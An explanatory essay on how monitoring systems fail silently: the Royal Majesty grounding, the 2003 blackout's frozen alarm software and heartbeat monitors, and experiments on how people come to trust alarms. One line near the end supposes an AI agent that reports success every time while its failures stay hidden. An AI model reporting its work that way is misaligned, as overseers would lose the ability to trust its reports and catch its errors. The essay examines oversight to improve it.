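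The second officer later admitted that he had not seen the BB buoy. He explained that the GPS had shown the ship on its route and that the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. He had inferred from the GPS that the ship must have passed the buoy, and he reported this as a sighting. The master had asked whether anyone had seen the buoy because a sighting would have been evidence independent of the displays, but the answer was based on the same GPS position the master already had.

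The master left the bridge at about 10:10 without checking the GPS or Loran-C himself. He said this was because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on its route. But the report of the first buoy was based on a mistaken identification, and the report of the second was based on the same faulty position as the map. If the second officer had said that he had not seen BB, the master would have had reason to doubt the map a little over half an hour before the grounding, or earlier if the officer had reported the buoy missing as soon as it was due.

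### What the lookouts and fishermen saw

The lookouts saw signs that something was wrong. At about 8:30 one of them reported a yellow light to the left of the ship, and shortly afterwards both reported several high red lights on the same side. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not generally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more. The master visited the bridge soon afterwards, but nobody told him about the lights.

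At 8:42 the crew of a fishing boat tried to call the ship by radio. They and the crew of a second boat agreed in Portuguese that the ship was in the wrong place, and the second crew then called in English, giving the ship's position. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the calls. It thought his failure to respond was reasonable, because the calls conveyed no urgency and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. That position would have revealed the error, but it was also a reason to think the call was for another ship.

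The second officer had also changed the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which Lützhöft and Dekker describe as normal practice near shore, since it shows nearby hazards more clearly. With the longer range he would have detected Nantucket. A depth alarm might also have warned him. The officers normally set it to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel. That evening it was still at 0, the setting they used in port to stop it sounding constantly, so its silence did not show that the ship was in deep water. At the usual setting it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

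A few minutes after the master left, a lookout reported blue and white water directly ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged this report too but took no action. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the ship's owner, Majesty Cruise Line, pointed out that a glance at the chart would have shown no shallow water in the lane where he thought he was.

At about 10:20 the ship veered suddenly. The second officer took manual control, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck the sandbank at 10:25 before the helmsman could carry it out. Five tugs pulled it free the next evening. Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

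### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the company's failure to train them properly in it, deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It listed inadequate international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

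Critics attacked the NTSB's findings from opposite sides. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* argued that the NTSB had concentrated on automation and almost left out the basics of navigation. That is a fair description of the statement of cause, but the full report discusses the buoys, lookouts and depth alarm at length and criticises both officers for poor watchkeeping.

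Lützhöft and Dekker think the NTSB put too much weight on the officers' shortcomings. They argue that accident reports list missed opportunities that didn't look like opportunities at the time. The second officer believed the ship was in its lane, and everything he heard could be made to fit that belief. He had also watched the rest of the crew rely on the map. They suggest that he thought of the BB buoy as a position, so when he said he had passed it, he meant that the ship had passed that point.

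This explains the officers' trust in the display much better than it explains the second officer's answer to the master. Three watch officers and the master all missed the letters SOL and DR, so the mistake was probably not the result of one person's carelessness. But the second officer could have believed that the ship was on course and still told the master that he had not seen the buoy. The master's written instructions required officers to notify him if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time, so they did not have to judge whether its absence mattered.

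The company required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not say how and had no rule requiring them to compare GPS with Loran-C.

### Changes to the equipment and the training

The owner replaced the receiver after the accident. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping organisations, the new model could not use dead reckoning and sent blank positions when it lost its satellites, which should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. The old receiver had switched to dead reckoning and kept sending plausible positions, which made the fault so hard to notice.

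In 1997 the NTSB recommended that bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them and alert the crew to any large difference. It wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silenced them, and devices to explicitly label dead-reckoning positions in the messages they send each other. It also called for failure modes and effects analysis, a method already typical in aerospace, in which engineers work through how each part could fail and what would follow. Such an analysis of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge would have had to cover what the autopilot would do if the receiver lost its antenna.

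The NTSB also recommended formal training. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, by reading manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under supervision. Because he had practised in routine conditions, he probably had very little experience of recognising a malfunction. STN Atlas offered courses, but the company had not bought any and no international rule required it to. The NTSB also asked the company to make sure officers used landmarks, depth readings and more than one source of position, and told the master whenever they failed to find an important navigation mark.

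Some of the technical proposals later became standard. According to the documentation of gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, version 2.3 of the message standard added a field for the type of position, with a code for dead reckoning. The code helps only if the receiving device reads it, and the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not read the earlier mark. *Adoption of New Amended Performance Standards*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, requires a failure analysis for integrated bridge systems. The IMO's *Resolution MSC.401(95)* (2015), a standard for ships' satellite navigation receivers, says that receivers should be designed to monitor their positions using several sources, so that independent sources can be checked against each other.

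## The blackout of August 2003: an alarm system that failed without notice

The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* still worked on the night of the grounding, but the fault that mattered could not set it off. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working altogether, and 88 minutes passed before anyone in its control room reported the problem. During that time the company lost three of its main power lines. Shortly after 4:00 p.m. the failures spread beyond Ohio and cut off electricity to an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

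The American and Canadian governments investigated the blackout together and published the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, produced a second account, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

### What alarms do in a grid control room

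Nobody can watch a whole power grid at once. Instruments at power stations and substations send readings, often every few seconds, to the control room's energy management system, the software operators use to see and control the grid. An alarm program checks the readings and alerts operators to the important ones. A status alarm means that equipment has changed condition, for example that a switch has opened and disconnected a line. A limit alarm means that a reading, such as a line's voltage, has gone outside its safe range. When an alarm goes off, operators hear a sound, see a change on the screen and find an entry in a log.

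Operators who know that their alarms have failed can still find the same information by checking the displays one by one. This is slow, and FirstEnergy's control room had no map board, the wall diagram on which many control rooms show every major line and plant. But the operators could have done it on 14 August, because accurate readings generally kept arriving after the alarms stopped. FirstEnergy's computers also passed these readings on to neighbouring organisations. The operators did not know the alarms had failed, so they had no reason to check.

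### Calls the operators did not believe

The last valid alarm came in at about 2:14 p.m. The alarm program then stalled while handling an event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had nothing that would detect such a failure, so no message reported the stall. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 2:14, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

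At 2:27 the Star-South Canton line touched a tree, and automatic switches disconnected the line and then reconnected it. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company that owned the other end, saw its own switches operate and phoned FirstEnergy five minutes later. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm and no log entry, and told AEP that they had seen nothing. At 2:51 they discussed the call among themselves with some concern, but did not pursue it.

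AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from the site that the protective equipment had operated. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP's staff dismissed their own correct record as a "fluke" and began checking their equipment for faults. FirstEnergy's false all clear had misled AEP too, even though AEP's instruments were working.

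Suspecting AEP's equipment would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working. But a confirmed report of a trip that had raised no alarm was also evidence that the alarms had failed, and the operators never considered this. They had some reason to, since the alarm program had failed before. One employee with experience as an operator told the investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to update slowly or die completely.

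By then FirstEnergy had permanently lost its Harding-Chamberlin line, which hit a tree at 3:05. The Task Force found no evidence in the control room's logs or transcripts that anyone there knew of the loss before the blackout. A second line, Hanna-Juniper, hit a tree at 3:32. Within minutes the operators of two power stations and a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania called about voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders. The control room operators now accepted that something was wrong, but thought it was "somebody else's problem", as one of them put it, because nothing showed on their own system.

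The Star-South Canton line tripped for the last time at 3:41. A minute later an operator finally told the company's IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating. At 3:56 the coordinator of a neighbouring region called to warn that another FirstEnergy line, Sammis-Star, was overloaded. The operators still could not confirm it and believed that AEP "must have lost some major stuff". Sammis-Star tripped just before 4:06. Over the next eight minutes more than 400 lines and 500 generating units shut down.

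The lack of alarms was itself a clue that the system had failed. According to NERC, scores of routine alarms would normally have printed before the operators began to suspect a failure. If 40 alarms were normal for 90 minutes and they arrived at random, the operators should have received about eight between 2:14 and AEP's first call, and the chance of receiving none from a working system was about 1 in 3,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true chance was higher, but it fell steadily as the afternoon went on. Such a clue is easy to miss because a missing alarm doesn't interrupt anyone.

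### What the IT staff knew

FirstEnergy's computers did report some of their own failures, but to the IT staff rather than the operators. Automatic pages went out after 2:20, when several remote terminals failed, and again at 2:41, when the main server running the alarm program went down. A backup server took over and received the stalled alarm program. The backup server failed at 2:54, which triggered another page. It protected the company against a broken computer but not against a fault in the software it inherited.

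With both servers down, the operators' screens at times took 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed, but the company maintained that they did not know the alarm program had failed until the operator told them at 3:42. The Task Force thought the staff would have understood that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but it found no indication that they told the operators, either when they started work on the servers or when they finished. The staff had no formal procedure for doing so.

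They restarted the main server at 3:08, three minutes after the first line was lost and 24 minutes before the second. Its diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected programs were running, so they concluded that they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in or fully tested the alarm program. NERC concluded that a full test would have revealed the failure immediately.

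Knowing that the alarms had failed would have given the operators a reason to go through the displays themselves and take AEP's calls seriously. It would not have brought the alarms back quickly, because only a complete shutdown and restart of the whole system cleared the fault. The staff did this early the next morning. They had considered it after 3:42, but the operators did not want to lose even more of their displays while the grid was in trouble.

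GE Energy, which supplied the software, told The Register (2004) that it had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault. According to a copy of the article on the Interesting People mailing list, the company's engineers reproduced the failure by deliberately slowing the system down, and identified the cause about eight weeks after the blackout. It was a race condition, a programming error that does damage only when operations overlap with particular timing. Testing seldom finds such errors. By Hanley's rule for uneventful records, three million hours without a failure are still compatible with a rate of one failure per million hours. If all of the more than 100 utilities that used the software ran it continuously, that rate would mean almost one failure a year among them.

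### MISO's forgotten switch

FirstEnergy's grid also had an outside overseer, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated the reliability of 37 local control areas. MISO relied on two linked programs for early warning. The first, a state estimator, combined readings from across the region into one consistent picture of voltages and power flows. The second, a contingency analysis, used this picture to simulate the loss of individual lines and power stations and see what would overload. The estimator normally ran every five minutes.

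Soon after noon the estimator's results stopped matching the readings because it was still counting a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to work on the problem, as the procedure required, and corrected the line's status. By 1:07 the analyst had good results from both programs and, thinking the system was restored, went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on. Nobody noticed until about 2:40 that they were still off.

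When MISO's staff turned the runs on again, the estimator still failed, because another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 2:02 and the model did not include the change. An engineer identified the line, but at 3:09 MISO's operators checked their outage schedule and wrongly told the engineer that it was in service. They learned of the mistake in a telephone call about twenty minutes later. The programs produced good results at 3:41 and were fully back to normal at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

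The automatic runs were back on before FirstEnergy lost its first line, so the harm from the forgotten switch was delay. If the estimator had been running, the mismatch would probably have appeared within minutes of 2:02. Working at the pace they later managed, the staff would have solved it at about 3:05. MISO could then have warned FirstEnergy that, with Harding-Chamberlin out, losing Hanna-Juniper too would overload a third line.

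The analyst confirmed with a manual run that the calculation was right, but did not test whether the program would run again in five minutes. FirstEnergy's IT staff ran diagnostics and found that the alarm program was running, without checking whether it was producing alarms. The crew at Three Mile Island had made the same mistake with the feedwater pumps.

### Signals that confirm a monitor is alive

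Engineers guard against this kind of failure with a *heartbeat*, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate device, often called a watchdog, restarts a timer whenever the signal arrives and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. With a signal every ten seconds and an alarm after three missed signals, FirstEnergy's operators could have known about the failure by 2:15.

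A later NERC rule requires every reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm program fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), which explains a companion rule, gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples. It adds that a stalled alarm program must not be able to disable the monitor. If a heartbeat monitor had run only on FirstEnergy's main server, it would have failed when that server did.

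The heartbeat also has to show that the alarm program is processing events. If it showed only that the program was running, it would have resumed at 3:08 and given the operators another false all clear. A better method is to add a harmless test event to the incoming readings every minute and check that it appears in the alarm log.

Even this shows only that an event can get from the input to the log, not that the sensors are accurate or the limits sensible. The depth alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, which the officers had left at zero, could have passed a heartbeat test until the ship ran aground. The heartbeat monitor can also fail silently, although a blackout would then require two failures at once. A working alarm system can still miss faults, so even with a heartbeat, its silence is only as reliable as the alarms themselves.

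People also have to receive the warning and act on it. The Task Force recommended that IT staff at FirstEnergy and MISO not change the effectiveness of any monitoring tool without the operators' awareness and consent. It called for procedures to tell operators about computer problems, training for operators and IT staff in recognising abnormal behaviour by automated systems, and annual independent tests of control room software.

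### Trees, training and the power to act

The three FirstEnergy lines failed because they hit trees that had grown too tall, not because the alarm system failed. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings at the time. FirstEnergy cleared the land under its lines on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, and a crew was cutting trees three spans away when Hanna-Juniper failed. NERC judged that with properly cleared land and such calm weather, the chance of losing the three lines in such quick succession would have been extremely small.

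Both investigations also blamed the way FirstEnergy ran its grid. The company had not studied how close the Cleveland and Akron area was to voltage collapse, and it did not routinely calculate what the loss of another line would do. Its operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator, and they seldom shared what callers had told them.

It is uncertain how much working alarms would have helped. They would have given the operators an hour's notice between the loss of Harding-Chamberlin and the cascade. NERC lists the lack of any way to detect an alarm failure as one of the causes without which the blackout might not have happened. But the Task Force thought it unlikely that FirstEnergy could have restored the lines, because trees were already touching them. Its modelling showed that the cascade could have been prevented by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland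 and Akron, an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, before Sammis-Star tripped. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and could disconnect few customers by remote control, so its operators might have acted too slowly even if alarms had warned them.

After the blackout, NERC ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes, and required operators across the industry to have at least five days of emergency training a year. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the grid's voluntary reliability rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

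## Laboratory experiments on how people learn to rely on alarms

Psychologists give students or pilots an imperfect alarm, set how often and in what way it will be wrong, and measure how often people check the equipment itself. This lets them compare how people respond to alarms with different error patterns. Investigators of the 2003 blackout could establish what FirstEnergy's operators believed, but they could not rerun the afternoon with an alarm system that had given fewer false alarms or failed more visibly beforehand.

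Many of these experiments test Meyer's argument, developed in papers from 2001 and 2004, that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. While the alarm is silent, an inspection can prevent damage only if the silence is false, so a person deciding whether to inspect needs to consider only the probability that the silence is correct. How often the alarm sounds for no reason is irrelevant to that decision.

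If the waterworks alarm sounds falsely in 20% of fault-free hours instead of 5%, but still catches 90% of faults, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 1.8% to about 0.45%. Silence remains almost as reliable, with a fault present in about one in 8,000 silent hours, compared with one in 9,500 before. If Meyer is right, the operator should respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, but should leave the pump alone during silence almost as readily as before.

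### False alarms and trust in silence

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that reviews and extends this research, describes an early test by Dixon and Wickens (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone on ten missions while watching its gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times in total. An alarm helped them monitor the gauges but made either five false alarms or five misses. Misses were associated with worse performance on the rest of the mission, as one would expect if people were checking the gauges when the alarm was silent. False alarms were associated with worse handling of the system failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two responses were relatively independent, which supports Meyer.

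Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of this experiment before its journal article appeared, and tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 2005). One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. A third had an alarm that gave three false alarms and missed one event, and a fourth had an alarm that missed three events and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which error it was more likely to make.

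| Alarm | Share of looking time spent on the gauges | Time to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 seconds after the failure |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 seconds after the alarm |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 seconds after the alarm |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 seconds after the alarm |

Most of this fits Meyer's argument. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm at all, but responded to an alarm as quickly as if it were perfect. The false-alarm group fits less well. Their alarm caught nine failures out of ten, yet they spent about as much time on the gauges as pilots with no alarm. However, the groups were small, and the alarm missed one failure, which gave these pilots some reason to keep looking.

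*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) removed this ambiguity by using alarms that made only one kind of error. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure. In the false-alarm group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Silence therefore always meant there was no failure, while an alarm was correct 56% of the time. In the miss group, the alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures, so an alarm always meant there was a failure, while silence was correct 56% of the time. A third group had a perfect alarm and a fourth had none.

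Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. When the alarm sounded, the miss group responded in 0.37 seconds and the group with the perfect alarm in 0.41 seconds. The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that participants without an alarm took to notice a failure.

False alarms, however, reduced both responses. The alarm's silence was never wrong in the false-alarm group, so people should have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But their tracking error before any alarm averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The miss group averaged 182, which was not reliably different from the false-alarm group. The false alarms had made people watch the gauge even while the alarm was silent. This effect of one kind of error on the other response is often called a crossover.

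In Rice (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. Dixon and colleagues had found no effect of misses on compliance, but with only eight people per group they could easily have overlooked a small one.

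Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the crossover also appears when an alarm makes both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits shown for two seconds. Before each grid, a red cue signalled that a 3 was present or a green cue signalled that it was absent. In two groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time and the green cues either 75% or 95%. In the other two, the green cues were right 90% of the time and the red cues either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured reliance and compliance by how far each cue shifted people's answers from those they gave without cues.

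People's compliance with the red cue did not depend on the accuracy of the green cue. But they relied on the green cue only when the red cue was right 95% of the time, not when it was right 75% of the time, even though the green cue was equally accurate in both cases. These percentages imply that the system with the less accurate red cue caught about 92% of the targets, slightly more than the other system.

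### Why false alarms spill over

False alarms may reduce reliance because they interrupt people and draw their eyes to the gauge. They may also lower a person's general opinion of the system. Dixon and colleagues point out that an operator can recognise a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss late or never. An operator who keeps seeing errors may conclude that the system is error-prone without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

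Dixon and colleagues also suggest that participants looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. If so, they had not come to distrust the silence. Preparing for an alarm would have been sensible, since one sounded in 72 of the 80 trials in the false-alarm group and was nearly as likely to be false as true. But if that was their plan, it failed, because they responded more slowly than people without an alarm.

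These explanations fit the experiment with the blurred digits less well. There was no second task to interrupt, participants could not look at an image in advance, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on a green cue as soon as they have any doubt about the system. The rewards did not justify this fear, because participants lost ten points for every mistake of either kind.

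In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), participants ran a simulated chemical plant. According to Schuler's summary, reducing the accuracy of alarms from 90% to 70% made people about 25% less likely to follow an alarm without checking. Reducing the accuracy of silence from 98% to 93% had the same effect on reliance on silence. The share of false alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of false silences had more than tripled, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to how many times more often a signal is wrong, they were about equally sensitive to both kinds of error, even though accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for alarms and only 5 for silence.

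In some experiments, more false alarms have helped. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned of possible collisions and was right 75% of the time. In one experiment it made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and in another, four times as many false alarms as misses. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less but steered better.

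The two results are easier to reconcile given how often each signal was correct. Between the two experiments with the aircraft display, the share of alerts that were correct fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. The pilots had more reason to rely on silence and only slightly less to believe the alerts. In the experiment with the joystick and gauge, false alarms reduced the share of correct alarms from 100% to 56%, and silence could not become more reliable because it was already always correct. Occasional false alarms may therefore do little harm to reliance if they come from a setting that catches more faults, while very frequent ones damage it.

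Faults were far more common in these experiments than in a control room. Half the trials with the gauge and with the digits contained a fault, compared with one hour in 1,000 at the waterworks. People who experience a fault every minute learn much faster how good their alarm is. The experiments are more realistic as a model of overseeing AI agents, which fail far more often than the pump does.

### When people stop looking

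In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one group used an alarm that missed four out of five failures. These participants knew that it missed failures, and they caught about 95% of the ones it missed. People do much worse when an automated system usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people without pilot training three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They steered, managed the fuel and supervised an automated system that detected and corrected engine malfunctions, stepping in when it failed. The automation stayed at 87.5% reliability for some participants and 56.25% for others, and for the rest it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

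When participants were busy with other tasks, those with steady automation checked it less often than those whose automation changed. This difference disappeared when the experiment was repeated with monitoring as the only task, so participants were able to see the failures. Neither group could tell from the screen which failure was coming next, but only the group with changing automation kept watching, which is a reason to worry about systems that behave consistently. The experiment is often cited in research on complacency.

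Mosier and Skitka distinguish two kinds of mistake with automated aids. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not point it out, which is the usual result of a false all clear. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid although other evidence contradicts it. The operators at Three Mile Island made an omission error when they left the valve open, and so did the officers of the *Royal Majesty* when they did not correct the ship's course.

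Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured omission and commission errors among students on a simulated flight task. The gauges were always correct, and some students also had an automated aid that was right in 88% of cases. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted those instructions. Professional pilots also make commission errors. In a simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every pilot who received a false message of an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed that it was running normally.

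The aid prompted participants for about 94% of real events. Even if they had acted on every correct prompt, they would have dealt with about 97% of all events, no better than people without the aid. They had moved their attention elsewhere, and the events they no longer noticed cancelled out the ones the aid caught. If people check less when an alarm improves, safety does not improve by the same amount.

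### The 70% threshold

If an unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid, there may be a level of reliability below which designers should not install one. Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for that level by comparing performance with and without an imperfect aid in 35 cases from published experiments. They scored each case by whether the aid made people perform significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability (the share of its judgements that were correct). The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

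This figure has become a widely used rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is limited. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They dropped studies that had no proper comparison without an aid, added newer ones, and measured how much the aid changed performance, not only whether the change was statistically significant. They estimated a threshold of 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

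Only two of the 12 studies showed harm from the aid. Both were by Dixon, Wickens and their group, and they used very similar tasks. Without them, the data show no threshold of reliability below which an aid does harm. In one of the other studies, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people with a visual search task, whereas an aid that was right 64% of the time made drone pilots worse at their other tasks. The threshold probably depends on how hard the task is without help and what else people have to do.

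A single percentage of correct judgements is also a poor measure of an alarm when faults are rare. The working waterworks alarm is right in 95% of hours because of its false alarms, while the dead one with the broken wire scores higher, at 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft software. Its reliability was well above the threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft that it had correctly left unflagged, but well below when they left these pairs out. They also found no reliable relationship between the share of alarms that were correct and the benefit of the aid, although their data were too noisy to rule one out.

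### How trust forms

Lee and See offer an account of trust, the attitude behind the behavior that these experiments measure. In their model, people base trust on what they know of an automated system's performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the system does and how well, such as how many faults the waterworks alarm has caught. *Process* is how it works. An operator who knows that the alarm measures vibration in the motor can work out that it may not detect a cracked pipe. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, for example to protect the motor rather than the water supply.

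People who know how a system works and what it is for can judge when to trust it, even in situations where they have not yet seen it perform. An operator at Three Mile Island who knew that the panel light showed only whether the solenoid had power would not have needed to see the light mislead someone before doubting it. Trust based only on performance is more fragile, because a person who doesn't know why a system failed cannot tell whether the failure affects everything else it does.

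Trust also affects the evidence people collect. People who rely on an alarm see less of the equipment it monitors, and those who have switched it off no longer see it work correctly, so trust or distrust can last long after it has stopped being justified.

One visible failure can lower trust more than many successes raise it, and some of this is justified. Suppose the waterworks operator is unsure whether the alarm is a good model, which catches 99% of faults, or a poor one, which catches 80%. Each fault the alarm catches multiplies the odds that it is the good model by 99/80, or about 1.24, and each fault it misses divides those odds by 20. The alarm has to catch about 14 faults to make up for one miss. If a fault occurs every 1,000 hours, an operator who works 160 hours a month would need more than seven years to see that many.

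Experiments show the same asymmetry. Schuler describes a study by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which participants identified underwater vessels with the help of an aid whose accuracy changed between 55% and 95%. Use of the aid rose slowly when it improved and fell more sharply when it got worse. In an earlier study by Manzey and colleagues (2012), an aid's errors affected people more than its successes did.

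The calculation assumes that the operator sees the miss, but often the operator doesn't. Over the 100,000 hours in the waterworks example, the operator would find out about nearly all of the 4,995 false alarms, because an engineer would visit and find nothing wrong. The operator would learn about only those of the ten misses that caused obvious damage. The alarm would seem overcautious to this operator, even if it missed more faults than its makers claimed.

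Trust in an alarm's silence grows over uneventful stretches, so hidden misses raise it, while visible false alarms lower it. Which effect is stronger depends on the system. Frequent false alarms at least keep people suspicious of a system, though partly for the wrong reason. Nothing similar happens when a system almost never raises a false alarm and its misses stay hidden, the extreme case being an agent that reports success every time.

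### Practising with failures

One way to correct this is to let people see the system fail before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 participants running a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnoses against the plant's data before acting. During training, one group saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the other only heard that it might. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant data each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

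The group that had experienced failures checked more, but on average neither group looked at everything needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was small and gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. Months of correct diagnoses could reduce it, since each one gives people another reason to skip the check.

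The result also suggests that a warning is a weak substitute for experience. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a warning in the autopilot's manual, but the only position failures they had experienced had set off an alarm. Training has to include silent failures to help people deal with them.

### Is checking less a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a person who misses a system's failure is not necessarily complacent. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and should look at a reliable system only occasionally. Even someone who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Most experiments on complacency did not do this.

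There is good evidence that people adjust their checking sensibly. Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants did two or more tasks at once with an imperfect alarm. As signals became more accurate, people more often followed them without checking, and checking declined in the studies that recorded it. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when alarms were about 70% accurate and when silence was about 60% accurate. Schuler concludes that people check when it is worthwhile. This is plausible, but the figures for checking after silence come from only two studies, and the 70% threshold with which Schuler compares them is doubtful.

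Schuler also ran an experiment in which 125 participants searched images for threats while doing a tracking task. They gradually moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best, giving up some search accuracy to do better at tracking. If researchers had scored only the search, this would have looked like carelessness. Schuler says the calculated strategy still needs testing.

Trust may not be what drives people's decisions to respond to alarms. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 56 people an alarm in a simulated chemical plant that was correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants could not check the alarms and had another task to do. The more accurate they thought the alarms were, the more often they responded. Their trust ratings did not explain this link, and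 were lowest when alarms were right half the time and higher at both extremes. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was, since participants could not learn how it worked.

These participants were not perfectly rational either. They gained two points for a correct decision about an alarm and lost two for a wrong one, so the best strategy was to respond to every alarm that was more likely true than false and ignore the rest. Groups whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to more than 90% of them. But people in the groups with less accurate alarms responded roughly as often as they thought the alarms were true. If 30% of alarms are true, responding to 30% of them at random earns an average of 0.32 points per alarm, while ignoring them all earns 0.80. Ignoring them would also have left more time for the other task.

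The students who searched for the digit 3 also used the signal too little. They would have done better if they had followed the cues and never looked at the images. Wickens and Colcombe note the opposite mistake, in which people keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, although they would do better without it. People check less when an aid is more reliable, as they should, but they may still check too much or too little.

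Moray and Inagaki's objection can also be applied to the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The group whose automation changed had more to gain from watching, because they could also learn from each look whether the automation was in a good or a bad period. Some of the difference between 82% and 33% may therefore have been a sensible response to uncertainty. But the participants with constant automation could discover that it was constant only by continuing to look, and they could not have known that it would stay that way.

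Checking rarely is easiest to defend when people know how often the system misses faults. An operator whose alarm has a broken wire does not know this rate. Besides catching a current fault, checking shows whether the operator's estimate of the rate is still correct, and a calculation that leaves out this benefit will recommend too little checking.

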